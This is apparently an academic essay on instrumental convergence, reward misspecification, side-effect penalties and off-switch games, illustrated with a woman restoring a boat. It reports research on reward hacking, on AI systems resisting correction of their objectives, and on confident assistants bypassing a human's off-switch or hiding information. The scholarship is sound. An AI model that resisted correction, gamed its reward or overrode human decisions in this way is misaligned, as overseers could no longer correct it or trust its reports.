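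### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that an agent could abandon its end without making any mistake about means. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for reasons. Because Omohundro and Bostrom want to predict what agents will do whatever their ends are, Southan and colleagues argue that the two can appeal only to means-rationality.

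Means-rationality requires an agent to take the means to the ends it has. Once the paperclip agent has swapped its end for making staples, it no longer has the end of making paperclips, so it neglects nothing by making staples. Before the swap, it hasn't yet failed to make any paperclips, so it never has an end that it is failing to achieve. Southan and colleagues accept that keeping an end usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they don't predict that AI systems will abandon their ends. They claim only that doing so would not violate means-rationality.

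An obvious objection is that the agent chooses to swap its end while it still wants to make paperclips. Keeping that end is a necessary means to making 100 of them, and the agent knowingly gives it up. Southan and colleagues reply that it is normally irrational for an agent to give up means it will need later, but not when what it gives up is the end itself, because by the time the agent fails to make paperclips, making them is no longer its end.

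This reply is wrong about where the mistake occurs. An agent can be irrational about means without failing at any end it has. Suppose a man intends to catch the six o'clock train, knows that he will sleep through it without an alarm, and doesn't set one. By luck, a neighbour's dog wakes him and he catches the train, but he was still irrational at bedtime. Likewise, the paperclip agent can be irrational at the first step even if it has no regrets at the second.

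Southan and colleagues have a better case if ends are intentions. The instrumental requirement treats them that way, and an agent can satisfy it by giving up the end. When the woman decides against restoring the boat, she gives up her intention to restore it, so she never intends to restore it while arranging to fail. A utility function, by contrast, still ranks outcomes while the agent decides whether to change it. If the paperclip agent chooses 10 paperclips while its function still ranks 100 above 10, it has not maximized that function.

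Each side has therefore proved something about a different kind of agent. Southan and colleagues have shown that coherence between ends and means doesn't by itself forbid an agent to drop an end. Their opponents have shown that if an agent ranks every act, including acts that change the agent itself, by how many paperclips it expects to result, it won't change its end when it expects 100 paperclips from keeping it and 10 from changing it. They haven't shown that every intelligent agent ranks its acts this way.

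An agent could value the second step by other rules, counting a staple as worth as much to an agent that wants staples as a paperclip is to one that wants paperclips:

| How the agent values the second step | Keep the end | Swap | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end it has now | 100 | 10 | Keeps its end |
| By whatever end it will have then | 100 | 200 | Swaps |
| It ignores the second step | 0 | 0 | Either |

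An agent that follows the second rule would want to acquire whichever end is easiest to satisfy. Pettigrew rejected this policy for Aneri because it gives her present values too little weight. An agent that follows the third rule has no reason to protect its end, but it also can't plan, so it would be of little use for running a factory.

A defender of goal preservation could say that the second agent's real final end is to get whatever it wants at the time, and that it would protect that end. This is consistent, but it weakens the prediction, because the agent could give up paperclips for staples, and then staples for something easier, and still count as having kept its final end. Predicting which ends an AI system will protect therefore requires knowing how it values the future as well as what it is trying to make.

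### What randomly chosen desires would favour

Gallow asks what an agent would do if nobody knew anything about its desires. The agent, called Sia, gives each way the world could turn out a number for how well it would satisfy those desires. Gallow makes three assumptions about the numbers:

1. Observers don't expect any one outcome to satisfy Sia better than any other.
2. An outcome is as likely to fall a given amount above the average as the same amount below it.
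3. Learning how Sia feels about some outcomes reveals nothing about how it feels about the rest.

In a single decision between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. The result is different when one decision leads to another. Suppose Sia can keep its desires and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or change its desires, after which it will certainly choose *a*. Sia may also care whether its desires change, so getting *a* with the old desires and getting *a* with the new ones are separate outcomes. If Sia keeps its desires, it gets whichever prize it now likes better, so it will change them only if it prefers *a* with new desires to either prize with the old ones. If each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, Sia keeps its desires two times in three.

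If Sia cares only about the prize, it never has a positive reason to change its desires. Half the time it prefers *b*, so it keeps its desires. The other half it prefers *a*, which it will get whether or not it changes them. If it then tosses a coin to decide, it keeps its desires three times in four overall.

Gallow's agent tends to keep its desires because that leaves it a choice it can make by its present standards. With nine prizes instead of two, and all ten outcomes equally likely to be its favourite, it would keep its desires nine times in ten. This supports Bostrom without assuming that the agent wants anything in particular. But Gallow assumes that keeping one's desires carries no penalty, and doesn't estimate how often real agents would face such decisions.

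The assumption of random desires is harder to accept. Engineers train AI systems for particular tasks, and Gallow grants that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want any one other thing. Someone who knew that a system wanted paperclips could work out directly whether a swap would serve that end, and would not need the two-in-three figure. Gallow's result is most useful to someone who thinks training leaves a system's ends almost entirely unpredictable.

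Gallow finds a similar tendency to keep options open, but none towards survival or acquiring resources, and concludes that these results at best weakly support the view that superintelligent AI would probably lead to catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that people also value keeping their options open, and that valuing something is very different from being willing to cause a catastrophe to preserve it. Similarly, an agent that would give up 9 paperclips to protect its end might not give up 90.

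Whether an agent has a reason to protect its ends depends on what it means to promote an end. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin starts from the widely held view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it promotes one of its goals. For example, someone who wants to stay dry has no instrumental reason to put up an umbrella full of holes. Some philosophers explain promotion in terms of probability, and others in terms of how well an action fits a goal. Sharadin argues that neither account supports Bostrom's claim that almost any superintelligent agent would have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources.

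That conclusion is about resources, and it seems to be less of a problem for the case for protecting ends. In the paperclip example the alternatives are explicit, and keeping the end leads to ten times as many paperclips. But if probability is what matters, the case still depends on what would happen without defences. If nobody is going to change the agent's end, defences don't make paperclips any more likely, so the agent has no reason to build them.

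An agent with several ends raises a further difficulty. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its whole set of goals. The same is true of preserving an end. If the woman's enthusiasm for the boat is fading, she could keep it alive by spending every evening in the shed. This would make a restored boat more likely, but she also cares about her children, and letting the enthusiasm fade may serve her ends as a whole better. The paperclip agent has only one end, so it never has to decide which of its ends to protect.

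### Whether a general intelligence would reflect on its ends

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, doubt that such a single-minded agent could also be generally intelligent. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence, meaning skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means, could go with almost any final end. Bostrom says that Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday may describe someone irrational, but the man could still be a brilliant planner. Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for this instrumental intelligence. They object that people who warn of superintelligent AI also describe it as surpassing humans in virtually every intellectual activity, and humans can reflect on their ends.

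Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such a system expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. To think of these things, it has to look beyond the board. Müller and Cannon ask why it would stop there and never consider that some things are more important than winning at Go, and they write that "the line seems to be arbitrary."

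Their human examples are less convincing. An adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win, because the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. A general may withdraw from a battle to win the war. Both look beyond the immediate task, but they do so to serve a further end. They are revising instrumental ends, which Bostrom expects intelligent agents to do all the time.

Müller and Cannon also consider four ways to deny that a superintelligent agent would revise its ends by reflecting on them: it couldn't reflect on them, it wouldn't, it would reflect but never revise them, or it would revise them but not act on the new ones. Häggström agrees that the agent could reflect on its ends, and thinks it would act on whatever ends it had. He leaves open how often it would reflect, but argues that reflection would rarely or never lead it to a new final end, except in special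 situations such as the kidnapping.

To decide whether preserving ecosystems is a better end than making paperclips, the agent needs a criterion, and its only end at that point is still making paperclips. It will therefore ask which end would lead to more paperclips, and the answer will usually be its current one. Häggström accepts that a Go-playing system could consider whether some things matter more than winning. But intelligence also involves rejecting false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "matters more" means "leads to more wins", the claim that something matters more than winning is false, and a very intelligent system would see that.

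The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip agent couldn't find a more fundamental measure of value and switch to it. Häggström answered that if it did, its end had never been to maximize paperclips, but only to make them until it found something worthier. Fehige reasons the same way when he says that a desire which vanishes on reflection was never there. Häggström admits that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final ends are possible, which is part of what he is defending. He also grants that his argument would mostly fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled it to act on them. He is sceptical that all three are true.

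Häggström is persuasive about an agent with one precise end. Such an agent has nothing else to judge the end by, and a single end can't clash with itself. But when he claims that the agent must use its old end as the criterion, he assumes, as the regress argument does, that a standard for correcting ends must itself be an end. The woman has many ends, some of them vague, and she can ask how well the boat fits with the rest. Häggström attributes people's flexibility about their ends to confusion about what they want. That may explain some of it, but someone who isn't sure what being a good mother involves may be right to be unsure.

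Müller and Cannon have shown that the ability to reflect on ends is part of what people ordinarily mean by general intelligence. But it doesn't follow that every capable planner would change its ends by reflecting on them. Humans who do this start with a mixture of attachments, and a designer could build a system without such a mixture.

### Resisting a change and re-examining an end

An agent can resist having an end changed and still re-examine that end when it learns the costs of pursuing it. The woman might refuse a pill from her brother that would cure her of her love for the boat, and then give up the boat a week later after thinking about her children. She wants any change in her ends to come from her own judgement. The carpenter in the boatyard, by contrast, accepts a new aim whenever the customer telephones but doesn't ask whether her boat is worth restoring.

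Omohundro and Bostrom's argument is about whether an agent would resist changes to its ends, while Müller and Cannon's is about whether it would re-examine them. Even a perfect maximizer can re-examine an end in one sense. Bostrom says that people want their *beliefs* about their final ends to change as they learn more about themselves, and an agent unsure of its final ends could welcome evidence about them without wanting anything different. It might also have a final end of holding only ends that survive reflection. Reflecting would then serve its present ends, so the argument for goal preservation would support it.

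An agent that protects its utility function can still take costs into account. Suppose an AI system plans the boat's restoration and tells the woman what to do each weekend. A finished boat is worth 40, and with rotten frames the work will cost 15 in money and 45 in weekends. If the system's utility function includes both costs, finishing is worth 40 − 60 = −20, so it tells her to stop. It would also resist anyone who tried to remove the cost of her weekends from its function, because it would then tell her to finish the boat, which its current function values at −20.

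Now suppose the designer forgot to include the weekends in the system's function. Finishing is then worth 40 − 15 = 25, so the system tells her to carry on. She complains, and the designer offers to add them. The corrected system would stop work. Stopping is worth 0 by the present function, so the system counts the correction as a loss of 25. It may understand how much the weekends matter to her, but it has no reason to accept the correction unless its function gives some weight to what she wants or to being open to correction, or the designer has removed its incentive to resist in some other way.

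## What happens when a fixed reward omits a cost

The planner whose designer left out the woman's weekends could learn how many she will lose without changing its advice. Suppose it expected her to lose 15 more weekends and now, predicting more accurately, expects her to lose 75. It still values finishing at 25, the boat's value less the money, because its function doesn't count weekends, so it ranks finishing and stopping as it did before. If it is unsure of the number and averages over all the possibilities, the result is still 25, because finishing is valued at 25 in each of them.

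Such a system responds to an omitted cost only when that cost affects something its reward function includes. If the planner learns that she will quit in disgust after forty weekends in a row, it has a reason to tell her to take a few off, because an abandoned boat earns it no reward. But it has an equally good reason to hide from her how many weekends are left, since that could also keep her from quitting.

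An article from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, describes a hypothetical domestic robot that has to cook a high-protein dinner when there is no meat in the house, and cooks the cat. According to the article, the robot doesn't understand that the cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value. But if its reward covered only the dinner, the robot could understand this perfectly and still cook the cat.

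### King Midas

In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), the computer scientist Stuart Russell defines the King Midas problem as AI systems pursuing fixed objectives that are misspecified. Midas wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold. In the version retold in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), his food turns to gold too, and he starves.

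Midas regrets his wish as soon as he tries to eat. He understands the cost, but the wish stays in force because his power depends on what he asked for, not on what he wants now. The woman could put down her tools when she found the rot, but Midas can't cancel his wish himself. In Ovid's telling, he survives because the god who granted it lets him wash it off in a river. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) jokes that this is why people who get three wishes from a genie always use the third to undo the first two.

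Russell thinks most AI research has followed what he calls the standard model, in which people supply an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. He traces this idea of rationality to Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means. Dewey would have called such an objective an aim imposed from outside.

Russell's main present-day example is the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media. Designers reward these systems for clicks or engagement, and Russell told the Senate that the systems learn to manipulate users into becoming more predictable, which tends to polarize those users. He based this on theory and simulations, and said that the companies' secrecy had prevented large-scale tests, so his claim was plausible but unproven for real users.

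### When a partial objective does serious harm

Russell warned in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system whose objective covers only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out when this is disastrous.

In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point getting more of one attribute means accepting less of another. She can't list everything she cares about, so she gives a robot a proxy objective that covers only some of it. The robot then keeps changing the world to raise its score on that proxy.

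Suppose the woman has ten weekends this summer. She spends *x* of them on the boat and *y* with her children, so *x* + *y* = 10, and her utility is ln *x* + ln *y*. A planner that divides up her time receives a reward only for *x*.

| Weekends on the boat (the planner's score) | Weekends with her children | Her utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | about 0 |
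| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.6 |

The planner appears to work well up to an even split. But its last step raises its score by 1 per cent and lowers her utility by 4.6, leaving her about three minutes with her children.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles down while the robot optimizes, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If it didn't, the robot could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise its score. This can be harmless if the minimum is tolerable. They then prove that optimizing any partial proxy eventually pushes utility below any level one cares to name if two conditions hold:

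1. For every level of utility, the possible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, if the robot changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad.
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The ten weekends meet the first condition if the attributes are ln *x* and ln *y*. Neither can exceed ln 10, so if their sum has to stay above some level, neither can fall without limit. They meet the second because the planner can bring *y* arbitrarily close to zero. If somebody guaranteed the children one weekend in ten, her utility would never fall below 2.20.

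The first condition can fail. If her utility were *x* + *y*, every division of the ten weekends would be worth 10 to her, and leaving out the children would do no harm. Diminishing returns make the omission harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources this uses. At *x* = 9.9, the sensitivity of boat weekends is about 0.1 and that of the children's weekends is 10, so moving a little more time to the boat loses about 99 times as much utility as it gains. Given some further assumptions about how utility and resource use add up, they show that the first condition holds whenever each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

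The assumption of diminishing returns is easy to accept, because people get them from most things they care about. But real attributes may not always compete for resources as they do in the model, and perhaps no one would let a machine optimize without limit.

The harm is smaller in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a recommender system. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. If the system's proxy covers only revenue and engagement, optimizing it can first raise the total to 20, with all four at 5. Further optimization lowers the total to about 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 and the other two at 0. The decline stops there because pushing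 diversity or well-being below zero wouldn't free any resources.

### Changing the objective as the work goes on

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways to avoid the harm. The first requires the robot to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. If its proxy correctly values the other attributes, every gain in its score is a gain for the person. Suppose the woman spends three weekends on the boat and five with her children, and has two free. The planner can give the boat the two free weekends, which raises her utility from 2.71 to 3.22. But if she starts with one weekend on the boat and nine with her children, no weekends are free and the planner can't change anything, although moving a few weekends to the boat would help her. A real robot would also need some way to avoid disturbing things that nobody had listed.

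In the second, the person checks the robot at regular intervals and can switch it off or give it a new proxy. This alone guarantees nothing, because the robot might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its score. The only sure way to avoid a loss would then be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot that takes from an omitted attribute only what it needs. The person rewards it for the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity, and changes the proxy before others overtake them. If the woman starts with one weekend on the boat and nine with her children, she should reward the planner for boat weekends and stop it at five, where the sensitivities are equal. If the planner can move 8.9 weekends before she next looks, she will have almost no time left with her children. The guarantee therefore holds only if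 the robot changes little between checks.

Combining the two methods leads to the best possible state. At each check, the person rewards the robot for the most and least sensitive attributes and has it hold the rest fixed. This requires the assumptions of both methods, and the person must also know how much each attribute currently matters to her, which the woman with the rotten boat was still working out.

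More recent work tries to reduce how much people have to specify. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a proxy reward function that someone has written and corrects it using people's preferences. In one traffic control test, the researchers removed the reward for vehicle speed, the main measure of traffic flow, and their method repaired the function after a single round of questions about preferences. This is encouraging for omissions that people can recognise when they see the results. But the researchers had a true reward function to compare with, which the woman doesn't have.

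### Charging for side effects

A designer who can't list every cost might instead charge the system for changing things. In a common form, the new reward is

*R*′ = *R* − *k* × *D*,

where *R* is the old reward, *D* measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and *k* sets the price of moving it.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares three baselines for measuring a system's effects, following earlier work by Victoria Krakovna, Alexander Turner and others. Comparing the world with its state at the start penalizes the system for changes it didn't cause, such as the children growing up. Comparing it with how the world would be if the system had done nothing since the start avoids this problem, but can penalize the system for the same act again at every later step. The paper favors comparing each action with doing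 nothing at that step, which penalizes each effect once and doesn't penalize inaction. It also penalizes only harmful changes, which requires an estimate of which changes are harmful.

The size of the penalty is also hard to set. Suppose the planner again starts with one weekend on the boat and nine with the children, and loses *k* for every weekend it takes from the children. Each weekend it moves to the boat gains 1, so it takes all nine if *k* is 0.9 and none if *k* is 1.1. A penalty per weekend that grows as the planner takes more can do better. With a reward of *x* − (9 − *y*)²/8, the planner stops at the even split. But to choose the 8, the designer must already know that an even split is best.

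A simple penalty can help if the designer knows exactly which behaviour to discourage. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated robot on a 25-cell grid with four pieces of dirt and a bin. The robot's reward came from a sensor that counted cells with no visible dirt, so covering dirt with a rug scored as well as removing it. The robot scored 23 out of 24 but delivered no dirt to the bin. Osei then deducted 2 points from a second robot's reward for each piece it covered and for still carrying dirt at the end, and added examples of proper cleaning to its training. The second robot also scored 23, but it covered no dirt and delivered two of the four pieces to the bin.

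Both robots had the same layout throughout training and testing, and Osei knew how they could cheat. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) covers cases where the designer can detect only some of the cheating. Without a penalty, the trained systems cheated often. When the researchers penalized the cheating they could detect, the systems ended up cheating often in ways the researchers couldn't detect. Penalizing one side effect can therefore lead a system to produce another that isn't penalized.

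A penalty also can't replace an end. *RLVP* (2026) adds penalties for an agent's conduct to a reward for completing its task. An agent with only the penalties can avoid them all by doing nothing, and when the researchers removed the task reward, the agent's success rate fell to zero in every run.

### Limits and what they cost

Instead of setting a price, a designer can set a limit. If *J* is the total reward a system expects from a way of acting, *C* is the total cost and *d* is the limit, it looks for

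the highest *J* such that *C* ≤ *d*.

Engineers usually solve this by turning the limit back into a penalty. They train the system to raise *J* − *λ*(*C* − *d*), where *λ* is a Lagrange multiplier. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training alternates between improving the system's behaviour and adjusting *λ*, which tends to rise when the system exceeds the limit and fall when it doesn't. The designer chooses how many weekends the planner may use, and training finds a value of *λ* that keeps it within that number. However, *CSPO* (2026) points out that the usual updates may overshoot the limit and then swing back and forth around it, and proposes smoother corrections.

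Once training has settled, the multiplier *λ* measures roughly how much the boat's value would rise if the limit allowed one more weekend of work. Suppose *w* weekends produce a boat worth 20√*w*. With a limit of 25 weekends, the boat is worth 100 and *λ* is 10/√25 = 2, so another weekend would add about 2. With a limit of 4 weekends, the boat is worth 40 and another weekend would add about 5. The planner could report these figures to the woman, and they might prompt her to reconsider the limit. But they measure only the boat's value, so she would still have to decide what a weekend is worth to her children.

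A limit on the average can also hide serious failures. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, trained small language models to refuse harmful requests and gave each training example its own multiplier. The resulting model refused every harmful request in one test, while its helpfulness score fell by 5 per cent. Existing methods, including limits on averages, lowered helpfulness by 9 per cent to reach the same refusal rate. Raising a single fixed penalty reduced moderate failures but left the worst ones largely unchanged.

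### Requirements that give way

A limit may turn out to be too strict, and the designer often can't tell until training shows what it costs. *Resilient Control* (2020) proposed that when disruptions are extreme enough, a controller should modify the problem it is solving in order to keep operating. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, applied the idea to machine learning, and *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* extended it to agents that choose a series of actions. The system relaxes each requirement by some amount *u* and pays a relaxation cost *h*(*u*), which the designer sets. It keeps relaxing the requirement until a little more relaxation would cost as much as it gained. With the common choice *h*(*u*) = *βu*²/2, this happens when

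*λ* = *βu*, or *u* = *λ*/*β*,

as *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) derives. Expensive requirements have large multipliers, so they give way most.

Suppose the designer tells the planner to reach a racing standard of 100 points in as few weekends as possible. With rotten frames, this would take 75 weekends. Lowering the standard saves 3 weekends per point at first, and the saving shrinks by 0.1 weekends with each point. With sound frames, the saving starts at only 0.6 weekends per point and shrinks at the same rate.

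| *β* | Standard if the frames are sound | Standard if they are rotten | Weekends if they are rotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99 | 95 | 61 |
| 0.2 | 98 | 90 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 96 | 80 | 35 |

With *β* at 0.2, the planner aims for 98 until it learns about the rot and then settles for 90. Giving up the last of those points saves 2 weekends and incurs a loss of 2. An onlooker would think the planner had revised its end because pursuing it took too much work, much as the woman did when she settled for a day boat. When a requirement is impossible to meet, Aristotle's doctor gives up his search, but the planner lowers the standard to one it can reach.

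The designer fixed the function *h*, including *β*, before anyone lifted the cabin floor. The planner applies that fixed trade-off to new facts. It has no step for reassessing whether a racing boat was worth wanting, or whether each point of quality should matter less now that the work keeps a mother from her children. In the terms used for the woman, it has shifted the balance between ends without changing what either is worth. Hounie and colleagues show that this method can be equivalent to an ordinary fixed penalty. This happens when the relaxation cost rises by the same amount for every unit of *u*, as long as the system doesn't do better than required.

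The designer also decides which goal can be relaxed. Suppose the planner has to build the best boat it can within a limit of 25 weekends. If the rot makes extra weekends more valuable to the boat, the same method will take more weekends from the children. Similarly, in the refusal experiments, helpfulness was the objective and safety the requirement. An automated judge rated 96 per cent of the model's responses harmless under strict requirements, but only 77 per cent with *β* at 20 and 60 per cent with *β* at 10 when Hounie and colleagues let the requirements relax. With relaxed requirements, the model also stayed closer to the original helpful one. That may sometimes be a good trade, but the system made it because of the value its designers chose for *β*.

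### The case for keeping the objective fixed

Defenders of fixed objectives can say that people can inspect them before a system starts work. For example, Osei proves that in her grid the rise in the sensor's score always equals the dirt delivered plus the number of acts that carry a charge. For the second robot, the equation is 3 = 2 + 1. If engineers allowed at most *K* such acts, the robot would deliver at least the rise in its score minus *K* on every run. Nobody could prove this about a robot that might change its objective halfway through. Explicit rules also make mistakes easier to find. The first robot's score of 23 is 3 above the 20 clean cells it started with, but Osei's accounts list a rise of only 2, so one of these figures seems to be wrong.

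Russell accepts that a fixed objective can suit puzzles and games, where designers can state what they want completely and correctly. He also told the Senate that engineers could mostly predict the behaviour of older AI systems, which they built from components they understood. He thinks deep learning has changed this, and that nobody knows what objectives large language models have acquired. If he is right, reading a reward function may not be enough to predict how a system trained on it will behave. The argument that a fixed reward makes behaviour predictable therefore works best for systems that calculate directly from the reward function, as the planner does.

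A defender can also argue that these failures come from what the objective omits rather than from keeping it fixed. If the planner's function had counted the weekends, its plan would have had the woman stop without any change of objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem likewise applies only to proxies that omit something. A planner that maximized ln *x* + ln *y* would stop at five weekends each without correction. Replacing one incomplete function with another might only change what is omitted.

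This argument is right about where the harm starts, but it requires someone to finish the list before the work begins. The woman had never heard of lead in old paint, so she couldn't have given it a value. A designer can also go wrong by adding a reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for a mere means can cause severe misalignment when the system can rarely reach the real end but can use the means often. Suppose a designer also gives the planner 1 point for each purchase of timber. The planner can earn 40 points by finishing the boat once, or 104 by buying timber every week for two years.

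Keeping an objective fixed may not cause an omission, but it does make the omission last. Designers have good reason to fix an objective and check it carefully when they can list everything that matters, as in chess. Otherwise, someone has to be able to change it later.

Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, would give part of that task to the machine. They call the standard model an extreme form of instrumentalism, and argue that a machine that efficiently pursues pointless ends isn't really intelligent. They want machines to respond to reasons for adopting ends. Such a planner could consider for itself whether a boat is worth two years of weekends. This would address the omission more directly than any of the repairs. But the designer could no longer predict what the planner would aim for, and someone would still have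 to judge whether its reasons were good.

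## Objectives designed to be corrected

Russell proposes a smaller change to the standard model than Wright and Sparks do. He would keep machines working for people but stop telling them exactly what people want. A machine would have to learn this from what people say and do. Because it could always be wrong, it would have a reason to let people correct it.

### Learning what somebody wants

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. She knows what she wants, but the robot doesn't. It starts with a probability for each thing she might want and updates these probabilities as it watches her.

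Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the robot a single "fixed objective", which is to maximize the human's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns what she wants. It can learn from watching her in the morning that she wants coffee, but it doesn't come to want coffee itself, which would be no use to her.

Since the person and the robot share a reward, she has a reason to teach it what she values. In one example, she can make two items, staples or paperclips, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. If she were alone, she would make two staples. But a robot that sees two staples may conclude that she cares mostly about staples and make 90 of them, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she loses only 0.02 on her own work, and the robot will probably make 50 of each, which are worth 50.

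### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simpler game to examine when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the boat planner is about to order oak for new frames. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the order being worth +10 to the woman and 0.4 to it being worth −10. She knows which value is correct.

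- Ordering now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Asking her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The planner asks the woman first, because she will stop it exactly when the order would be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a person is rational and knows what an action is worth to her, a robot never does worse by waiting for her decision, and does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare this to the theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The planner asks for the same reason the woman hired a surveyor, but it is learning about her rather than the hull.

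The advantage shrinks as the planner becomes more confident:

| Probability that the order is good | Order now | Ask first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A planner that is certain gains nothing by asking, so even a short delay would be reason enough to go ahead without her.

The woman may also give the wrong answer. If she does so with probability *e*, asking is worth 6 − 10*e*, which beats ordering now only if *e* is below 0.4. More generally, if the planner thinks the order is good with probability *p*, and *p* is at least 0.5, it should ask only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, meaning it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is. If *p* is 0.99, it would order without asking even if she got only two answers in a hundred wrong.

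Sometimes people would want a machine that its user can't switch off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. But a machine that is wrongly confident in its own judgment would reason the same way. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that when people's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what they want.

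Making a machine as uncertain as possible about its objective isn't a solution, because a planner that never became more confident would have to ask about every step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### When an uncertain machine doesn't defer

The off-switch result requires more than an agent that is uncertain about what people want. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that some agents would rather not learn what people want. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid evidence because the evidence could be misleading. An agent may also reasonably doubt that it will update its beliefs correctly, since exact updating is too hard even for powerful computers.

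The machine might also mishear the person's answer. In one of Neth's examples, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, so booking it is worth 40 on average. There is a 90 per cent chance that she will approve, in which case the hotel is worth 45 on average, so asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But if Rob confuses yes and no with probability *e*, asking is worth only 40.5 − 41*e*. Rob should therefore book without asking if it mishears more than about 1.2 per cent of the time.

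Even a perfectly rational person whom the machine hears perfectly may not know enough to decide. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant with some code for deleting a woman's files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

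| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| She has the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should say no if she has the old version and yes if she has the new one. The average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So an assistant that wants only what is best for her will bypass her half the time.

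The boat planner could be in the same position if it has examined the frames and she knows what her children need. Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine can pass on everything it has observed, nothing is lost by leaving the decision to the person. But they also show that adding a little communication between the two, or giving the person more information, can make the machine defer less often. A planner that tells her there is rot, but not how much, might therefore be harder to correct than one that tells her nothing.

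A robot can also become impossible to correct by misreading what people do. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. The next block can go at the side or on top if she wants an L shape, but only at the side if she wants the other shape. Suppose the robot gives the other shape a probability of 0.2 and assumes that she chooses each block as if she were working alone. If she puts a block at the side, the probability rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3, so the robot still completes the L. It also completes the L if she puts a block on top, so she cannot stop it with either move.

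Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that expects the person it is helping to choose blocks partly as signals. Someone who wanted the L could have made this clear by putting a block on top, so the robot takes a block at the side as a sign that the person wants the other shape. They prove that this approach solves the whole assistance game when a single action can reveal what the person wants. For assistance games in general, finding the best strategy takes too much computation to be practical.

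### Reading a written objective as evidence

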